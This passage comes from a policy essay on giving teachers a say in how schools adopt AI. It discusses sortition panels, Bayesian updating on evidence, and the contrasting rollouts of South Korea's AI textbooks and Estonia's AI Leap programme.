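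Some organisers invite more people who speak about teachers than teachers themselves. The Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (2026) summarises a roundtable the institute held with the National Education Union in July. It describes the participants as sector experts, leaders of school groups and academics. Some of them may well teach, and the union can speak for its members, but a teacher with a full timetable is unlikely to be free to attend.

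A ministry can deal with much of this by choosing teachers by lot. Suppose a tenth of teachers work in schools without a reliable connection. A panel of 10 would have a 35% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 30 would have a 4% chance. Teachers can still refuse, and the busiest will drop out first unless the ministry pays for someone to cover their lessons.

Teachers also have their own interests. They might oppose a tool that exposes weak teaching, or welcome machine marking because it frees their evenings even though the feedback is worse. The usual reply, that suppliers and ministers have interests too, shows only that teachers are no worse. A better answer is to vary teachers' influence with the question. They could have the main say on workload and classroom methods, and share decisions about marking with parents and pupils. Their interest in workload is also useful information.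 If a rule on declaring AI use takes every teacher two hours a week, the ministry needs to know before teachers start taking the kind of shortcuts Lipsky describes.

The objection that teachers lack technical knowledge has some force. *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (Donald, 2026) cites a Royal Society survey in which only 14% of teachers felt confident in the technical, practical and critical sides of AI literacy together. But confidence can rise quickly. In the Tanzanian pilot, which began with a three-day workshop, the share of teachers who felt very confident using AI tools for their own professional learning rose from 15% to 63%. These were self-ratings from 27 people, and they do not measure what the teachers knew.

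A stronger reply is that different decisions require different knowledge. A teacher can see that a homework rule is unenforceable without understanding machine learning. Lawyers should judge whether a contract lets the supplier train its models on pupils' essays. Ministers rely on lawyers for such questions, and a panel of teachers could too.

### Consulting while the technology changes

The most practical objection is that consultation is slow, while AI changes quickly. *Governing AI in education* (Gulson, 2026) explores ways for the public to take part in governing AI in Australian schools. It draws on two workshops held in Sydney in March and October 2024, but was published in February 2026. Publishing takes longer than consulting, but a minister who had waited for the paper would have received advice based on conversations up to two years old.

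A week before Cambridge published its report, England's Department for Education published one on this problem, also with eight principles. *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) is meant for cases where technology moves faster than research can deliver definitive evidence. Donald chairs the department's Science Advisory Council, whose working group wrote the report. She explains that the principles cover how to combine different sources of evidence, assess their limits and update conclusions as new findings arrive, a process called "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation".

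In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability and revises it according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The report is about evidence in general, but the method also suggests a way to use teachers' views quickly. Take a ministry that thinks a chatbot has a 50% chance of helping pupils learn English, and suppose, with invented figures, that it gets two pieces of news:

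| Evidence | How often it appears if the chatbot helps | How often it appears if it doesn't | Probability that it helps, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | – | – | 50% |
| After two weeks, a panel of teachers reports widespread copying | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| After three months, a small trial finds a gain | 80% | 20% | 57% |

The teachers' report is three times as likely if the chatbot doesn't help, so the odds that it helps fall from 1:1 to 1:3. The trial result is four times as likely if it does help, which raises the odds to 4:3. The ministry could pause the chatbot after two weeks and reopen it in a few schools after three months, without waiting for a final answer. To do this honestly, the ministry would need to know how often teachers' panels are wrong, which it could learn only by comparing their past reports with later trials.

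This is still consultation, and the council is not a strong example of involving teachers. The Department for Education lists twelve members, of whom eleven are academics or researchers and one is a structural engineer. One of the academics, Rose Luckin, co-wrote Cambridge's 2024 paper on generative AI. None is listed as a serving schoolteacher, much as in the Indian curriculum committee, though the council's working groups can bring in outsiders and this group may have done so.

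The Department for Education has already shown that it can consult people quickly on an unfamiliar subject. It had 108 parents and pupils spend four to six hours each learning about AI in education, debating it and reaching a view. Teachers could do the same in a single training day. A panel of 30 could then meet online for half a day each term to comment on draft rules, and every rule could carry a date for its next review. The panel would take 45 teacher-days a year, which is very little for a national ministry.

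Others want the government itself to respond faster. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) covers a proposal for a rapid response unit on AI in schools and a recommendation that inspectors mark schools down for weak AI strategies. Such a unit could run the teachers' panel, but without the panel it might only produce unworkable rules faster.

England is spending £24 million on testing education technology in more than 1,000 schools and colleges. In *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) objects that product trials can't show what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves. In *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, Downes (2026) quotes the researcher Ben Williamson, who thinks the plan for a national standard in AI tutoring leaves no room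 for "wider democratic deliberation".

Their complaint suggests a good answer to the objection about speed. Whether fifteen-year-olds should learn to write an essay unaided is a question about the purpose of school, and a new AI model will not make the answer out of date. A ministry can therefore spend a year on it with teachers, parents and pupils. The panel that meets online can handle more urgent questions, such as which chatbot to permit this term.

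### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea had more than two years to consult teachers before its AI textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025. The education ministry began outlining them in late 2022, and an executive order in January 2023 widened the official definition of a textbook to include them, according to Breeze in Flow's *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback*. The textbooks were President Yoon Suk Yeol's main education reform. The software was meant to analyse pupils' work as they did it and give each pupil feedback. Teachers could then give weaker pupils more support and stronger ones harder material, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*.

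The ministry responded to criticism by holding back the AI textbooks for Korean and home economics and delaying those for social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers, and the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed a "balanced approach". The money came to about $1,500 for each of South Korea's roughly half a million teachers, far more than India or Indonesia could spend.

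A rival organisation, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, criticised the programme. In December 2024 it surveyed 2,626 teachers, and 98.5% called the training for the textbooks insufficient, according to Seoulz, an English-language website. The union's position may have attracted other critics to the survey, but the figure is too high to dismiss. The two organisations also show how a ministry can find a teachers' body to support almost any plan.

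Teachers thus seem to have influenced the list of subjects but not the decision to have AI textbooks or the launch date. They were only consulted, and fairly late. When lessons began, devices and networks failed in many schools, and teachers had to provide technical support with little preparation.

By then the textbooks had become a partisan issue. The National Assembly had passed a bill to downgrade them, the government looked likely to veto it, and regional education offices were issuing conflicting policies, according to Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'*. A week before the school year, critics claimed that the ministry had cut special grants to regions where fewer than 15% of schools had adopted the textbooks, which the ministry denied, according to the newspaper's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* If the claim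 was true, schools were less free to refuse the textbooks than they appeared.

On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly stripped the textbooks of their official status (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). Schools may still use them as supplementary material, but the programme lost its legal and financial basis. The amendment also moved the definition of a textbook from a government decree into the law itself, so a later minister can't reverse the change by decree (Asia Business Daily, *AI Textbooks to Be Downgraded Again to "Educational Material" Status... Publishers Outraged*).

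South Korea's new government might have cancelled the programme even if teachers had liked it, because it was a favourite project of the previous president, Yoon. He lost office in April 2025 after his short-lived declaration of martial law, and the Democratic Party, which had opposed him, then won the presidency. The party drafted the amendment and passed it unilaterally, according to AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. The complaints about training and technical support are consistent with the programme having failed because the ministry neglected teachers, but they don't prove that it did.

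The regional figures support the same conclusion. Seoulz reports that adoption reached 98% in some subjects in Daegu, a conservative city, but stood at 8% in liberal Sejong, 9% in South Jeolla and 12% in Gwangju. The national programme was the same everywhere, so poor training can't easily explain this gap. A school can adopt a textbook that its teachers dislike, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that teachers in Daegu were content.

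Involving teachers earlier might still have helped. They would probably have asked for a slower start in fewer subjects, which would have left less to undo. The next government would have found it harder to drop a programme that both teachers' organisations supported. Teachers might also have rejected the whole idea in 2022, which the ministry would have considered a failure but which might have saved public money. The vote does not show whether the textbooks helped pupils learn, and the one semester they had official status in classrooms was too short to find out much.

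### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme, AI Leap (*TI-hüpe*), also began with national leaders. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) describes it as a partnership between the president, the state and the private sector, with a foundation set up on the president's initiative. The state and companies each pay half, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Neither account lists teachers among the founders.

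Teachers had more to do afterwards. According to AI Leap's *For whom and when*, support for them was due to start in August 2025, with a learning community in each school, training and a website for sharing materials. Pupils across the country got the programme's learning app only in late January 2026, so teachers had a few months' start. Euronews (2026) writes that AI Leap is meant to make teachers "co-creators of the new system", but it is hard to know how much they have created.

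AI Leap's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is voluntary and that 99% of upper secondary schools joined in the first year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Schools therefore also had a real say in one decision, whether to join, though the head may have made it alone.

The results so far are about use. In March 2026, about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers were in the programme. By then, 7,700 pupils had activated the app and just under half of those used it each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. So about two months after its release, fewer than one in five of the programme's pupils used the app regularly. In an earlier test with around 900 pupils, many liked being asked questions instead of getting answers.

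Estonian teachers' use of AI has risen sharply. In late 2024, 47% of those in one study had never used it at work. In a spring 2026 survey of AI Leap's programme for teachers, 95% of nearly 800 respondents had used AI at work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* ("No teacher should be left alone in the age of AI"), a 2026 article in the Estonian teachers' weekly Õpetajate Leht. If all the respondents came from the 4,900 teachers, about one in six answered. Use also doubled in a year among British teachers, who didn't have AI Leap, so the programme can't explain the whole rise in Estonia.

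Averages hide large differences between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026, and was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). Five schools are a small sample, but a learning community in each school should have solved this kind of problem first.

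Demand from other schools is strong. AI Leap expanded to vocational schools in September 2026, and *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports that its head, Ivo Visak, said some of their principals had been almost cross with him for starting elsewhere. The programme is waiting for an impact study before it approaches younger children, a precaution India did not take with Class 3. AI Leap also publishes a summary of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which it says covers school culture, teaching and the role of technology companies as well as the app. AI Leap's own trial is meant to test whether pupils learn more, and the programme expected the findings late in 2026.

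Estonia's smooth start has several possible explanations besides its treatment of teachers. It has 1.36 million people, fewer than many Indian districts. The upper secondary curriculum is flexible, which is why AI Leap began there. Estonian 15-year-olds came first in Europe in mathematics and science in the latest PISA survey (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, *PISA 2025*, 2026). They took the tests before AI Leap reached schools, so the programme did not cause the results, but strong schools may well have made it easier to introduce. In the Education Technology Society podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu discusses why other countries might struggle to copy the programme.

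| | South Korea | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The education ministry, under President Yoon | The president, with the state and companies |
| Teachers' part in the decision to start | None apparent | None apparent |
| Teachers' part afterwards | Criticism reduced the number of subjects | Learning communities, and schools could decline |
| What schools received | An official textbook | An optional app and training |
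| Result so far | Loss of official status after one semester | Extension to vocational schools; effect on learning unknown |
| Other explanations | A change of government and party conflict | A small country, strong schools, older pupils |

Teachers in both countries seem to have had no part in the original decision, so the comparison can't show what happens when they do. Estonia differs in that it supported teachers before pupils got the app and let schools refuse. A right to refuse, which Indonesian schools also have for the coding and AI elective, is a form of involvement that takes little effort to offer.

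South Korea could provide a better test than any comparison between countries. Within one region, some schools probably took the AI textbooks because their teachers wanted them, and others because the education office did. Researchers could ask why each school took them and compare how often the two groups' pupils used the software. The schools would all have had the same textbooks, training and local politics.
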